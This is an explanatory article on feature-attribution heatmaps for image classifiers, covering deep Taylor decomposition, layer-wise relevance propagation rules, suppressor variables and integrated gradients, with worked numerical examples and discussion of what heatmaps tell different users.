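# Feature-attribution explanations of image classifiers: deep Taylor decomposition and what heatmaps tell a user

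## What does a heatmap over a classified image claim to explain?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "boat". Most modern image classifiers are large neural networks, and a person who sees only the output "boat" cannot tell what in the picture led to it. Researchers therefore compute a heatmap, a second picture of the same size that colours each pixel according to its share in one of the classifier's outputs. The number that determines a pixel's colour is called its attribution. Many papers call a heatmap a saliency map.

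### From pixels to class scores

A digital picture is a list of numbers. The colour images in a lecture by Johnson (2022) are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so the classifier's input has 3,072 numbers. Its output is ten scores, one for each class, and the highest score decides the label. The softmax function can then turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanations usually start from the raw score, or logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores when they searched for images that maximise a class, because lower scores for the other classes are enough to raise the probability of "boat".

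A deep neural network computes its scores in layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a non-linear function. A common choice is the rectifier, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights using many labelled images. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and the network is one function from pixel values to class scores.

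The gradient of that function gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the class score changes when that pixel's value increases slightly and all other pixels stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes the rates for all pixels.

### A linear model

Without its layers and rectifiers, the classifier is a linear model. Its class score is the sum S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the x's are pixel values, the w's are weights and b is the bias. As an example, we can use an image of three grey pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and set the bias to zero.

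| Pixel | Value | Weight | Weight × value | Weight × (value − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Sum | | | 1.1 | −0.9 |

The score of 1.1 is the sum of 1.6 from the first pixel, −0.5 from the second, and 0 from the third, which is black. Attribution in its simplest form is this list of contributions. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, defend it on the intuitive grounds that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the image.

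An attribution explains the score for one class, since each class has its own weights. In a four-pixel example from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025), an image gets a cat score of −96.8 and a dog score of 437.9. Its brightest pixel, with a value of 231, lowers the cat score by 115.5 and raises the dog score by 300.3.

Even for a linear model, there is more than one way to divide the score among the pixels. The bias belongs to no pixel, so in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) spread it evenly. With a bias of 0.3, the black pixel above would receive 0.1. They also warn that pixel values can add up to the correct total without giving a meaningful explanation. One could divide the score of 1.1 in proportion to the absolute size of each term, which gives the first two pixels about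 0.84 and 0.26. The total is correct, but the second pixel now appears to support a class that it counted against.

A larger decision is what to compare each pixel with. Weight times value compares each pixel with black. The last column of the table compares each pixel with mid-grey, which changes the third pixel from irrelevant to the strongest evidence against the class. The column sums to −0.9, which is this image's score minus the 2.0 that an all-grey image would get. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use a formula of this kind for linear models, with the average value of each feature as the reference. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, every method that splits a prediction into a sum needs some such reference, whether or not its users state it. So the linear case is uncontested only once people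 agree on what "absent" means.

### Why a deep network has no ready-made sum

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) note in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that linear models perform poorly at recognising images. Deep networks do better because of their non-linear steps, but those steps also mean that the output is no longer a sum of separate pixel contributions. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) from two pixels, where white is 1 and black is 0. When both pixels are white, the output is 1. Blackening either one reduces it to 0, so each pixel seems to account for the full 1, and together they seem to account for 2, although the output is only 1. The formula does not determine how to divide the output between them, so someone has to choose a rule, such as an even split, which looks fair here.

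The gradient alone doesn't solve this problem. When both pixels are white, the output rises one for one with each of them. When both are at 0.4, the total inside the neuron is −0.2, so the rectifier outputs zero and a small change to either pixel has no effect. A linear model has the same weights for every image, but a network's gradient holds only near one image. Simonyan and colleagues accept that limit and replace the network, near a given image, with the linear function that best matches it there (a first-order Taylor expansion). The expansion omits the higher-order terms, most of which involve several pixels at once and are therefore hard to divide among single pixels.

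Heatmaps grew out of sensitivity analysis, an older method that ranks a model's inputs by how steeply the output changes with each. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to a network with 1,000 image classes and displayed the gradients as pictures. In 2015, Bach and colleagues switched from explaining the slope of a class score to explaining the score itself, which they divided among the pixels layer by layer. Deep Taylor decomposition, from the same year, uses calculus to derive rules for this kind of division.

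### Four things a person may want explained

Suppose a network labels a photograph "boat". One person wants to know why this photograph got that label. An engineer may care more about the steps in between, such as which neurons respond to masts or water and how later layers combine those responses. A buyer may want to know how the network treats boats in general, including boats on trailers. If something looks wrong, it may be useful to ask which training images made the network behave this way.

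Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar four-way division and class heatmaps as explanations of individual predictions. Explaining a model's general behaviour takes more than that, and they describe, for example, a technique that groups large numbers of heatmaps to find recurring patterns. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to input features, training examples and internal components, and argue that much the same techniques serve all three. For example, one can remove a pixel, a training image or a neuron and record what happens to the output. Because the techniques are so similar, it is easy to forget that the scores in a heatmap are only about the pixels of one image.

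A heatmap is therefore a result-level explanation, meaning an account of one output in terms of its input that leaves out the steps between them. A process-level explanation describes those steps. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, mark the same boundary when they say that they seek a "functional" understanding of a model and not a "mechanistic or algorithmic" one. What counts is the thing the user receives. Deep Taylor decomposition works back through every layer and needs the network's weights, yet it delivers one number per pixel, with the inner workings gone from view. (British regulatory guidance has a different use for similar words. In the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI summary*, from the country's data-protection regulator, a "process-based" explanation covers how an organisation governed the design and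 deployment of its system.)

### Used, changeable, informative

People read a bright patch on a heatmap in at least three ways: that the network used these pixels, that altering them would change the output, or that they carry information about the class in the real world. All three are often true at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

The three-pixel model already shows that the pixels contributing to a score can differ from those that would most change it. Its third pixel is black and contributes nothing to the score, but it has the largest weight, so brightening it would raise the score fastest. Samek and colleagues found the same difference in real images. For a photograph of a scooter, sensitivity analysis marked stretches of empty street, because motorbike-like shapes placed there would have raised the scooter score. Their own method, which divides up the score, marked the scooter.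 Montavon, Samek and Müller write that the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, while a decomposition shows what makes it a car in the first place.

"Would change the output" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the size of the change. In the two-pixel neuron with both pixels at 0.4, no small change affects the output, but turning both pixels white raises it from 0 to 1. Most attribution methods also don't measure the effect of an intervention. Sarpong and Commey class them as measures of association relative to a chosen reference, which become causal only under assumptions about the data that people rarely state.

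A classifier can use a pixel that, on its own, carries no information about the class. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example, adapted here to pixels. The brightness of a pixel on an object is a signal s, which depends on the class, plus the daylight d. A pixel on a nearby wall shows only the daylight. A linear classifier with weights 1 and −1 computes (s + d) − d and recovers the signal exactly. With s = 0.4 and d = 0.5, the attributions are 0.9 for the object pixel and −0.5 for the wall pixel, a large share for a pixel whose brightness alone doesn't indicate the class.

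Statisticians call a variable like the wall pixel a suppressor because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) therefore distinguishes features that are statistically related to the target from features that influence the model. The wall pixel influences the model but is not statistically related to the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification, and include gradient methods and deep Taylor decomposition among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

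Whether that is a fault depends on what the heatmap is meant to show. If it should reflect the computation, the wall pixel belongs on it, because painting the wall would change the score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) instead tentatively defines an important feature as one with a statistical association to the target, and by that standard the wall pixel is a false positive. Haufe and colleagues go further and doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning here, since the daylight cancels out and the score does not vary with it. A fair reply is that the wall pixel does carry information about the class for anyone who also knows the object pixel, a conditional dependence that the 2023 paper itself points out. To make progress, the two sides need to specify whether "informative" means informative alone or in combination with other pixels.

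A feature can also be informative even though the model never used it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving body mass index out of its inputs. They compared two versions of Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory. The version based only on the model gave body mass index an attribution of zero. The version that uses correlations in the data gave it a nonzero attribution, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues consider both versions legitimate for different purposes.

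### Who is asking

A developer who wants to repair or simplify a classifier needs to know what it used, whether or not that makes sense to anyone else. Samek and Müller recommend giving developers all the available information, down to single pixels and including negative evidence. For a developer, the wall pixel is a correct and perhaps valuable finding.

Haufe and colleagues give the example of a radiologist acting on a model's cancer diagnosis. She is likely to trust the diagnosis if the heatmap marks tissue she finds suspicious, but might dismiss the model if the heatmap marks something else. Both reactions assume that the heatmap shows where the disease is visible. However, the heatmap could well mark healthy tissue because a sound model uses that tissue to correct for the scan's overall brightness, and the radiologist would then reject the model for the wrong reason.

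The person affected by the output, such as a patient or a loan applicant, often wants to know what would have to be different. Chen and colleagues tested this with a model of loan default. They moved each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order given by the attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster when the attributions reflected the model than when they reflected correlations in the data. This helps an applicant who only needs a better score. It helps a patient less because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, treating a symptom can change a model's output without affecting the disease. Hardly anyone can act on advice about the pixels of their own scan, either. Samek and Müller propose coarse, smoothed heatmaps for ordinary users, partly to foster trust. Smoothing makes a heatmap easier to accept, but the patient learns nothing more from it.

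## How does deep Taylor decomposition compute a heatmap?

A method that divides a class score among the pixels layer by layer needs a rule for how much each input of a neuron receives. In their 2015 preprint on deep Taylor decomposition (revised version published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2017), Montavon and colleagues derive such rules from a small Taylor expansion at each neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the earlier method of Bach and colleagues, already had rules, but the preprint describes the choice among them as "mainly heuristic".

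### Conservative, positive, consistent

The method requires an output f(x) that is never negative. Zero means the object is absent from image x, and a larger value means more of the object or more certainty that it is present. The method assigns each pixel p a relevance Rₚ(x). A heatmap is conservative if its relevances add up to the output for every image, so that Σₚ Rₚ(x) = f(x). It is positive if no relevance is ever negative, and consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

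A consistent heatmap must be blank when the output is zero, because non-negative numbers add up to zero only if all of them are zero. Conservation alone would also allow positive and negative patches that cancel. However, requiring positivity amounts to assuming that nothing in the image counts against the class. In the linear model with three grey pixels, the second pixel lowered the score by 0.5, and a positive heatmap cannot show that.

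These definitions exclude very little, as Montavon and colleagues point out. A heatmap that spreads the output evenly over all pixels of every image is consistent, and so is one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. They conclude that nobody can list in advance all the properties that make a heatmap meaningful, and that the meaning has to come from the algorithm that produces it. Their later proofs that a rule is "consistent" therefore establish only a property that the first-pixel heatmap also has.

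In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues consider a simple case where the right way to divide the output among pixels is fairly clear. The output is already a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, so each pixel's relevance is its own term. If the pixel has an "off" value at which its term is zero, the relevance equals the drop in output from switching the pixel off. Deep networks don't have this form, but a Taylor expansion can approximate their output as such a sum.

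### Expanding the whole network at once

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function's value at x from its value and slopes at a nearby reference point x̃:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ) + ε

The ε stands for the higher-order terms. If x̃ is a root point, where f(x̃) = 0, the first term is zero and the output is a sum of one term per pixel plus ε. Each pixel's relevance is its term in this sum, which is the slope of f with respect to that pixel at the root point, multiplied by the difference between the pixel's values in the image and at the root point.

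The preprint illustrates this with a cartoon of a photograph showing a building among trees. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. The difference between the two images contains only the building, so the trees and sky get no relevance. In general, a good root point removes whatever made the output positive and otherwise stays as close to the image as possible. The nearest root is the obvious candidate. For a smooth function, the slopes there point in the same direction as the difference from the image, so every product is positive. The result still isn't conservative, because ε is usually not zero.

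Finding the nearest root of a large network is impractical because the search has to evaluate the network many times and may get stuck, since the problem is not convex. Even if the search succeeds, the root may be useless. Montavon and colleagues cite earlier work on large networks in which people could not tell the nearest root from the original image. The difference between the two is then faint noise that doesn't show the object. Bach and colleagues had already considered looking for a root on the straight line between the image and an image of another class, but they expected poor results because points on such a line are unlikely to resemble natural images.

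A network small enough to work by hand has the opposite problem. Take three pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 2 (white), with values x = (1, 2, 1), and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) = 3

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 2

The output is h₁ + h₂ = 5. It is zero only if both inner sums are zero or negative. The two sums add up to x₁ + 2x₂, so the first two pixels must both be black. The third must then be black too for h₂ to be zero. The only valid root is therefore the completely black image, which has nothing in common with the original. Near the original, the output equals x₁ + 2x₂, so multiplying each pixel's slope by its distance from black gives relevances of 1, 4 and 0.

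This is gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by the function's slope with respect to that pixel. Montavon and colleagues show in their 2017 tutorial that the same result holds for any rectifier network without biases. Shrinking the image towards black leads to a root on the same linear piece of the function, where ε is exactly zero. The heatmap is therefore conservative, but its reference point is far from the image.

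Sensitivity analysis is also a kind of Taylor expansion. Its reference point is an infinitesimal step from the image, in the direction in which the output falls fastest, and each pixel's relevance is proportional to the square of the output's slope with respect to that pixel. The output at this point is almost the same as at the image, so nearly all of the score stays in the first term of the expansion and is not assigned to the pixels.

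### One expansion per neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single hard expansion with many easy ones. Suppose that relevance Rⱼ has already arrived at neuron j. The method treats Rⱼ as a function of the activations xᵢ in the layer below and expands that function at a root point x̃⁽ʲ⁾ of its own. Neuron j then sends to input i the amount

Rᵢⱼ = (∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ at x̃⁽ʲ⁾) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)

The relevance of input i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ, and the procedure then repeats one layer down. If every neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received, the total stays the same from the output to the pixels. In the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which is conserved at each junction and therefore in the circuit as a whole.

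Each step is simpler than decomposing the whole network at once. In the top layers, the expansion only has to identify the neurons that represent "cat", which are far fewer than the pixels. By the bottom layer, earlier steps have already assigned relevance to neurons that cover the cat's part of the image, so each expansion involves only a few neighbouring pixels.

### From root points to rules

The simplest network on which to carry this out has one layer of rectifier neurons, whose activations add up to the output:

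xⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ), output = Σⱼ xⱼ

Montavon and colleagues require every bias bⱼ to be zero or negative. Every neuron then outputs zero when the input is all zeros, so at least one root exists.

The output is the sum of the neurons' activations. Activations cannot be negative, so the sum is zero only when all of them are zero. Expanding the output around that root point gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation, Rⱼ = xⱼ. In the example, h₁ gets 3 and h₂ gets 2.

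For the step from a neuron to the pixels there are many possible root points, and each way of choosing one leads to a different rule. The preprint's supplement derives all of them in the same manner. Choose a direction v and move from the image along it until the sum inside the neuron reaches zero. Since the neuron is linear as long as it is on, the distance to the root is easy to compute:

xᵢ − x̃ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = vᵢ · Rⱼ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ

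The slope of the neuron with respect to input i is the weight wᵢⱼ. Multiplying slope by distance gives

Rᵢⱼ = (vᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ vᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ) · Rⱼ

So the direction alone determines how the relevance is divided. In the table below, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise, and l and h are the lowest and highest values a pixel can have.

| Rule | Direction vᵢ | Input's share is proportional to | Meant for | Heatmap of (1, 2, 1) |
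|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | wᵢⱼ | wᵢⱼ² | any real-valued input | (2.67, 1.17, 1.17) |
| z⁺ | xᵢ if wᵢⱼ > 0, otherwise 0 | xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ | inputs that are never negative, such as rectifier activations | (1.50, 2.83, 0.67) |
| z^B | xᵢ − lᵢ if wᵢⱼ > 0, xᵢ − hᵢ if wᵢⱼ < 0 | xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ | pixels between fixed bounds | (1.70, 2.20, 1.10) |

The w² rule uses the root nearest to the input in ordinary distance, which is found by moving from the input along the neuron's weight vector. For h₁, with weights 2, 1 and −1, this root is (0, 1.5, 1.5). The squared weights are 4, 1 and 1, so the relevance of 3 splits into 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The weights of h₂ all have the same size, so its relevance of 2 is split equally among the three pixels. Pixel values affect only the total relevance each neuron distributes, so a black pixel with a large weight can receive a lot. The nearest root may also lie outside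 the permitted range of pixel values, although it doesn't here.

The z⁺ rule keeps the root inside the permitted range when inputs cannot be negative. It lowers the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others unchanged. Once all the positive contributions are gone, only negative ones and the bias remain, so the neuron must switch off along the way. For h₁, the root is (0.25, 0.5, 1). The first two pixels contribute 2 each and receive relevance of 1.5 each, while the third receives none because it lowered the sum. For h₂, the second pixel contributes 2 and the third contributes 1, so they receive 1.33 and 0.67.

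Both heatmaps add up to 5, but they rank different pixels highest. The w² rule ranks the first pixel highest because of its large weight in h₁. The z⁺ rule ranks the second pixel highest because it is bright and raises both neurons. The two heatmaps are equally good by the definitions above.

The z^B rule (B stands for the box of permitted values) takes into account both the lower and upper limits on pixel values. It moves inputs with positive weights towards their lowest value and inputs with negative weights towards their highest. With bounds of 0 and 2, h₁ switches off at (0.4, 0.8, 1.6), and the third pixel gets 0.6 of h₁'s relevance although it lowers the neuron's sum. In effect, the pixel gets relevance for being darker than it could be. This is useful when dark areas are informative, such as the hole in a handwritten zero, because the z⁺ rule would give those pixels no relevance.

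The third pixel has no net effect on the output near this image, because it raises h₂ exactly as much as it lowers h₁. Gradient × input therefore gives it zero, but all three rules give it positive relevance. The rules treat each neuron separately, so the pixel's negative effect on h₁ does not cancel its positive effect on h₂.

Montavon and colleagues prove that each rule is consistent by showing that the shares of a neuron's relevance are never negative and add up to one, so no relevance is lost. The shares are undefined only when all of them would be zero divided by zero. In that case no input contributes positively, so a neuron with a bias of zero or less is inactive and has no relevance to redistribute. They also acknowledge that the z⁺ and z^B rules use the nearest root on a particular line segment, which is quick to find, rather than the nearest root in the permitted range. Mathematical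 criticism of the method has since focused on this freedom in choosing root points.

### Deeper networks need a relevance model

In the one-layer network, a hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is a known function of the pixels. With more layers, relevance no longer equals activation. A neuron that responds to fur may be strongly active and still irrelevant to the score for "boat", because its activation contributes little to that score through the layers above. Its relevance depends on its inputs and on everything above it, but a Taylor expansion needs a function of the inputs alone. Montavon and colleagues propose two stand-in functions, which they call relevance models.

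The min-max model is a small network that learns to predict the relevance. It has the same form as the one-layer network:

yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢvᵢⱼ + aⱼ), predicted Rₖ = Σⱼ yⱼ

Here the v's are new weights, and the bias aⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗvₗⱼ + dⱼ) depends on the relevances Rₗ in the layer above. If nothing relevant in that layer matches the pattern that yⱼ detects, the bias keeps yⱼ switched off. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual relevance. Since the bias is never positive, the rules for the one-layer network apply directly, but they conserve relevance only up to the prediction error. The method also requires training extra models, which is a substantial burden when the original network may already have taken weeks to train.

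The training-free model gets by with algebra. Suppose that neuron k pools a group of rectifier neurons xⱼ, by taking their sum or their maximum for example, and that the z⁺ rule has already explained the layer above. The relevance of neuron k is then a product of three factors:

Rₖ = (Σⱼ xⱼ) · cₖ · dₖ

The first factor is the familiar sum of activations. The second, cₖ, is the pooled value divided by that sum. The third brings in the layers above:

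dₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σₖ′ xₖ′wₖ′ₗ⁺

The model treats cₖ and dₖ as constants, which is an approximation because both depend on the activations xⱼ. The relevance is then a constant times the output of the one-layer network, so the same rules follow.

Montavon and colleagues defend the approximation in the journal version. The pooling factor cₖ doesn't change if all activations in the group grow by the same proportion or two of them swap values, and in a large group independent fluctuations should resemble swaps. For the top-down factor dₖ, they argue that the activations enter most directly through one term in a sum over many neurons, so their effect should be small. These are plausibility arguments and don't bound the error. In a max-pooling group with activations 3 and 1, for example, cₖ is 0.75, and raising only the second activation to 3 reduces it to 0.5. If neuron k is the only active input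 to a neuron above, the sum has just one term and dₖ depends strongly on k's activation.

Checking the heatmap's total would also not reveal a poor approximation. The shares at each neuron add up to one whether or not dₖ is really constant, so the training-free heatmap is always conservative.

Deep Taylor decomposition first runs the image through the network once and stores all activations. It sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its score, then passes that relevance backward, using the z⁺ rule in every layer except the lowest and the z^B or w² rule for the step to the pixels. For a colour image, it adds up the relevances of each pixel's three colour channels. Computing the relevances takes one backward pass of ordinary matrix multiplications.

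### What the 2015 and 2017 experiments tested

Montavon and colleagues first tried the rules on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Each input was 28 × 56 pixels and showed two digits side by side. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. It had 400 hidden neurons and one output. The target output was 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 was present and 0 if not, so that every positive image would have about the same amount of relevance to distribute. During training they kept all biases at zero or below, as the theory requires.

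They compared four heatmaps for this network: sensitivity analysis, a Taylor expansion of the whole network at an approximate nearest root, and deep Taylor decomposition with the w² and z^B rules. All four put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis also marked the empty border of the image. The whole-network expansion was selective but missed parts of the digit. The w² heatmaps were blurred and slightly misaligned with the strokes, as expected, because the w² rule ignores pixel values when it distributes relevance. The z^B heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit and lined up with it.

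Two numerical checks accompanied the heatmaps. Scatter plots compared the sum of the pixel relevances with the network's output, and histograms counted negative relevances. The whole-network expansion lost a large fraction of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition passed both checks, as the proofs guarantee for this network. The checks confirm that the code matches the derivation, but a uniform heatmap would also have passed them.

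Montavon and colleagues tested the relevance models on a second network, which had two layers of 400 rectifier neurons with a pooling layer of 100 units between them. In the journal version, they report that sensitivity analysis and the whole-network expansion performed poorly with the added depth and left some relevance on the distractor digit, whereas deep Taylor decomposition was less affected by the distractor. The min-max heatmaps were nearly conservative, and the training-free heatmaps were fully conservative. The two kinds looked about equally good, and they take this as a sign that the approximation holds in practice. This is some evidence, but it comes from one small network and a visual comparison of a dozen images.

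They then applied the training-free version to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two image classifiers of that period with 1,000 classes. The preprint shows results for eight photographs and a volcano, and the journal version shows four of those photographs and the volcano. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and both frogs in another photograph, but mostly not distracting background such as the horizontal lines above the cat. Sensitivity analysis highlighted one frog more than the other and missed part of the shark's outline. On the volcano, relevance lay on both sides of the edge between mountain and sky. A close-up also showed a regular grid, finer for GoogleNet than for CaffeNet, which came from the spacing at which each network's first layer samples the image. Some of the fine texture in such a heatmap therefore comes from the network's layout rather than the picture.

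These large networks don't meet the conditions of the theory. They have positive biases, which the researchers treated as extra neurons. These neurons can absorb relevance, so the pixels' relevance no longer adds up to the full score. The researchers also skipped the normalisation layers during the backward pass.

Someone judging heatmaps by eye also can't tell how much of a heatmap's appearance comes from the network and how much from the heatmapping procedure. In a photograph of overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour, a good deal of relevance went to the background. The preprint attributes this to the scene confusing both the network and the procedure. But if the network did use the background, the heatmap should be diffuse rather than confined to the sheep. The same uncertainty applies to GoogleNet's sharper heatmaps, which the researchers attribute to its higher accuracy.

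Neither version tested with users whether the heatmaps helped them, or compared the heatmaps of two classes for the same photograph. The digit network had only one output, so there was no second class to compare. The researchers also left out any broad quantitative comparison with other methods and referred readers to separate work.

### How the rules relate to LRP

Bach and colleagues had defined LRP by the requirement that every neuron conserve relevance, which many rules satisfy. Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to the contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ, both positive and negative. In the three-pixel example, this rule gives (1, 4, 0), the same as gradient × input.

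The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to a neuron, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 100 and −99. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The ε rule adds a small constant to the total. With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to 50 and −49.5, and half of the relevance disappears. The αβ rule distributes relevance separately over the positive and negative contributions and weights the two parts by α and β, where α − β = 1 in the notation of the later papers. With α = 2 and β = 1, the three-pixel heatmap becomes (1, 5.67, −1.67), which also adds up to 5, but the third pixel is now strongly negative.

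With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative part drops out, leaving the z⁺ rule. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore provides a root point and a derivation for one setting of a rule that its inventors had chosen by trial. The preprint's supplement compares the two methods' heatmaps visually. Deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar across networks, whereas the best LRP settings varied. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 suited CaffeNet but made GoogleNet's heatmaps too sparse and produced a large amount of negative relevance on the digits. However, LRP's heatmaps were sharper, showed less of the grid pattern and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image.

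Later work extended the derivation to more rules. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues simplify the relevance model to a neuron's activation times a constant. They argue that if this holds in one layer, it also holds approximately in the layer below, because summing over many neurons dilutes the effect of any single activation. Under this model, the basic rule corresponds to a black reference point, and the ε rule to one between black and the actual input. The newer γ rule increases positive weights by a chosen factor but keeps the negative ones. With γ = 1, the example gives (1.31, 3.31, 0.37), which is between the results of the basic and z⁺ rules. As γ grows, the result approaches that of z⁺. The αβ rule has no such derivation for other values of α and β.

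Such a derivation supports a rule less strongly than it may seem to. For the ε rule and the basic rule, the formula came first and the matching reference point came later. Because the framework allows several rules that produce different heatmaps for the same image, the case for any one of them depends on whether its reference point makes sense for the layer.

That is also how Samek and colleagues use it. Drawing on earlier studies, they recommend different rules at different depths of a typical image classifier:

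- The basic rule suits only the very top layers, where the function is simple. Deeper down its heatmaps become noisy, which they attribute to a reference point far from the data.
- The ε rule works well in the fully connected layers near the output and in the uppermost convolutional layers (layers whose neurons each look at a small patch). It suppresses neurons whose contributions are weak or contradictory.
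- The γ rule, or αβ with 1 and 0, is for the lower convolutional layers. The effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate there, and favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of pixels.
- The z^B rule is for the step to the pixels, or the w² rule if the input has no fixed range.

The original method, which uses the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer, is still the suggested starting point for an unfamiliar rectifier network, partly because it has no parameter to set. According to the same chapter, its heatmaps are somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers, and later tests found that they change little when a different class is explained. But the method did better than a mixture of rules in quantitative tests on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes.

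In 2015, Montavon and colleagues wrote that one advantage of deep Taylor decomposition is that it needs no tuning. Samek and colleagues instead suggest that, when an objective measure of explanation quality is available, users try different combinations of rules and parameters and keep the one that scores best.

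## How do other attribution methods work, and why do their heatmaps differ?

Deep Taylor decomposition needs a network's weights and a rule for every layer. Most other attribution methods need less. Some use only the gradient of the class score, and others use only the score itself, which they recompute for altered copies of the image. Each method compares the image with something else, and much of the difference between heatmaps comes from what that something is. In the formulas below, f(x) is the class score of image x, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

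### Slopes and saturation

The plain gradient heatmap gives each pixel the size of the output's slope, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. The slope measures the effect of a tiny change in that pixel, so it is zero wherever the output has levelled off, or saturated. For example, the one-pixel function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with the pixel's brightness until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though removing the pixel (setting x to 0) would lower the output from 1 to 0. Rectifier networks can contain this function because it equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to argue against gradients and add that saturation makes gradient heatmaps of photographs favour irrelevant features.

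Gradient heatmaps of deep networks also look speckled, because the slope can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Sarpong and Commey point out that an average of signed slopes is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of f, whereas an average of absolute slopes is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Adding more noise makes the heatmap less speckled, but the heatmap then describes a wider neighbourhood of images and this particular one less closely.

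Gradient × input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, estimates how much the score would drop if a pixel were made black, assuming the slope at the image stays constant. In rectifier networks without biases, these estimates add up to the score. The estimate can fail in networks with biases, such as one that computes min(x, 1). At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the estimate is 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

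### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting slopes along a path. They choose a baseline image x′, usually black, and fade it into the actual image along a straight line. Each pixel's attribution is its average slope during the fade, multiplied by the change in its value:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For min(x, 1), the fade runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The slope is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, the whole output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Software approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking the sum and adding steps if it doesn't match this difference.

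The weak point is the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which gives zero to any pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline, however the network uses that pixel. A black baseline therefore removes every black pixel from the heatmap. Suppose a neuron responds to a bright pixel next to a dark one by computing max(0, x₁ − x₂), where 0 is black and 1 is white. For the image (1, 0), it outputs 1. Integrated gradients attribute all of this output to the bright pixel if the baseline is black, giving (1, 0), and all of it to the dark pixel if the baseline is white, giving (0, 1). Yet the output depends on both pixels, since making the first black or the second white reduces it to 0.

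Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. Both baselines in this example have a score of exactly zero, so that check can't choose between them. (The z^B rule of deep Taylor decomposition, which considers both limits of the pixel range, splits the output evenly here.)

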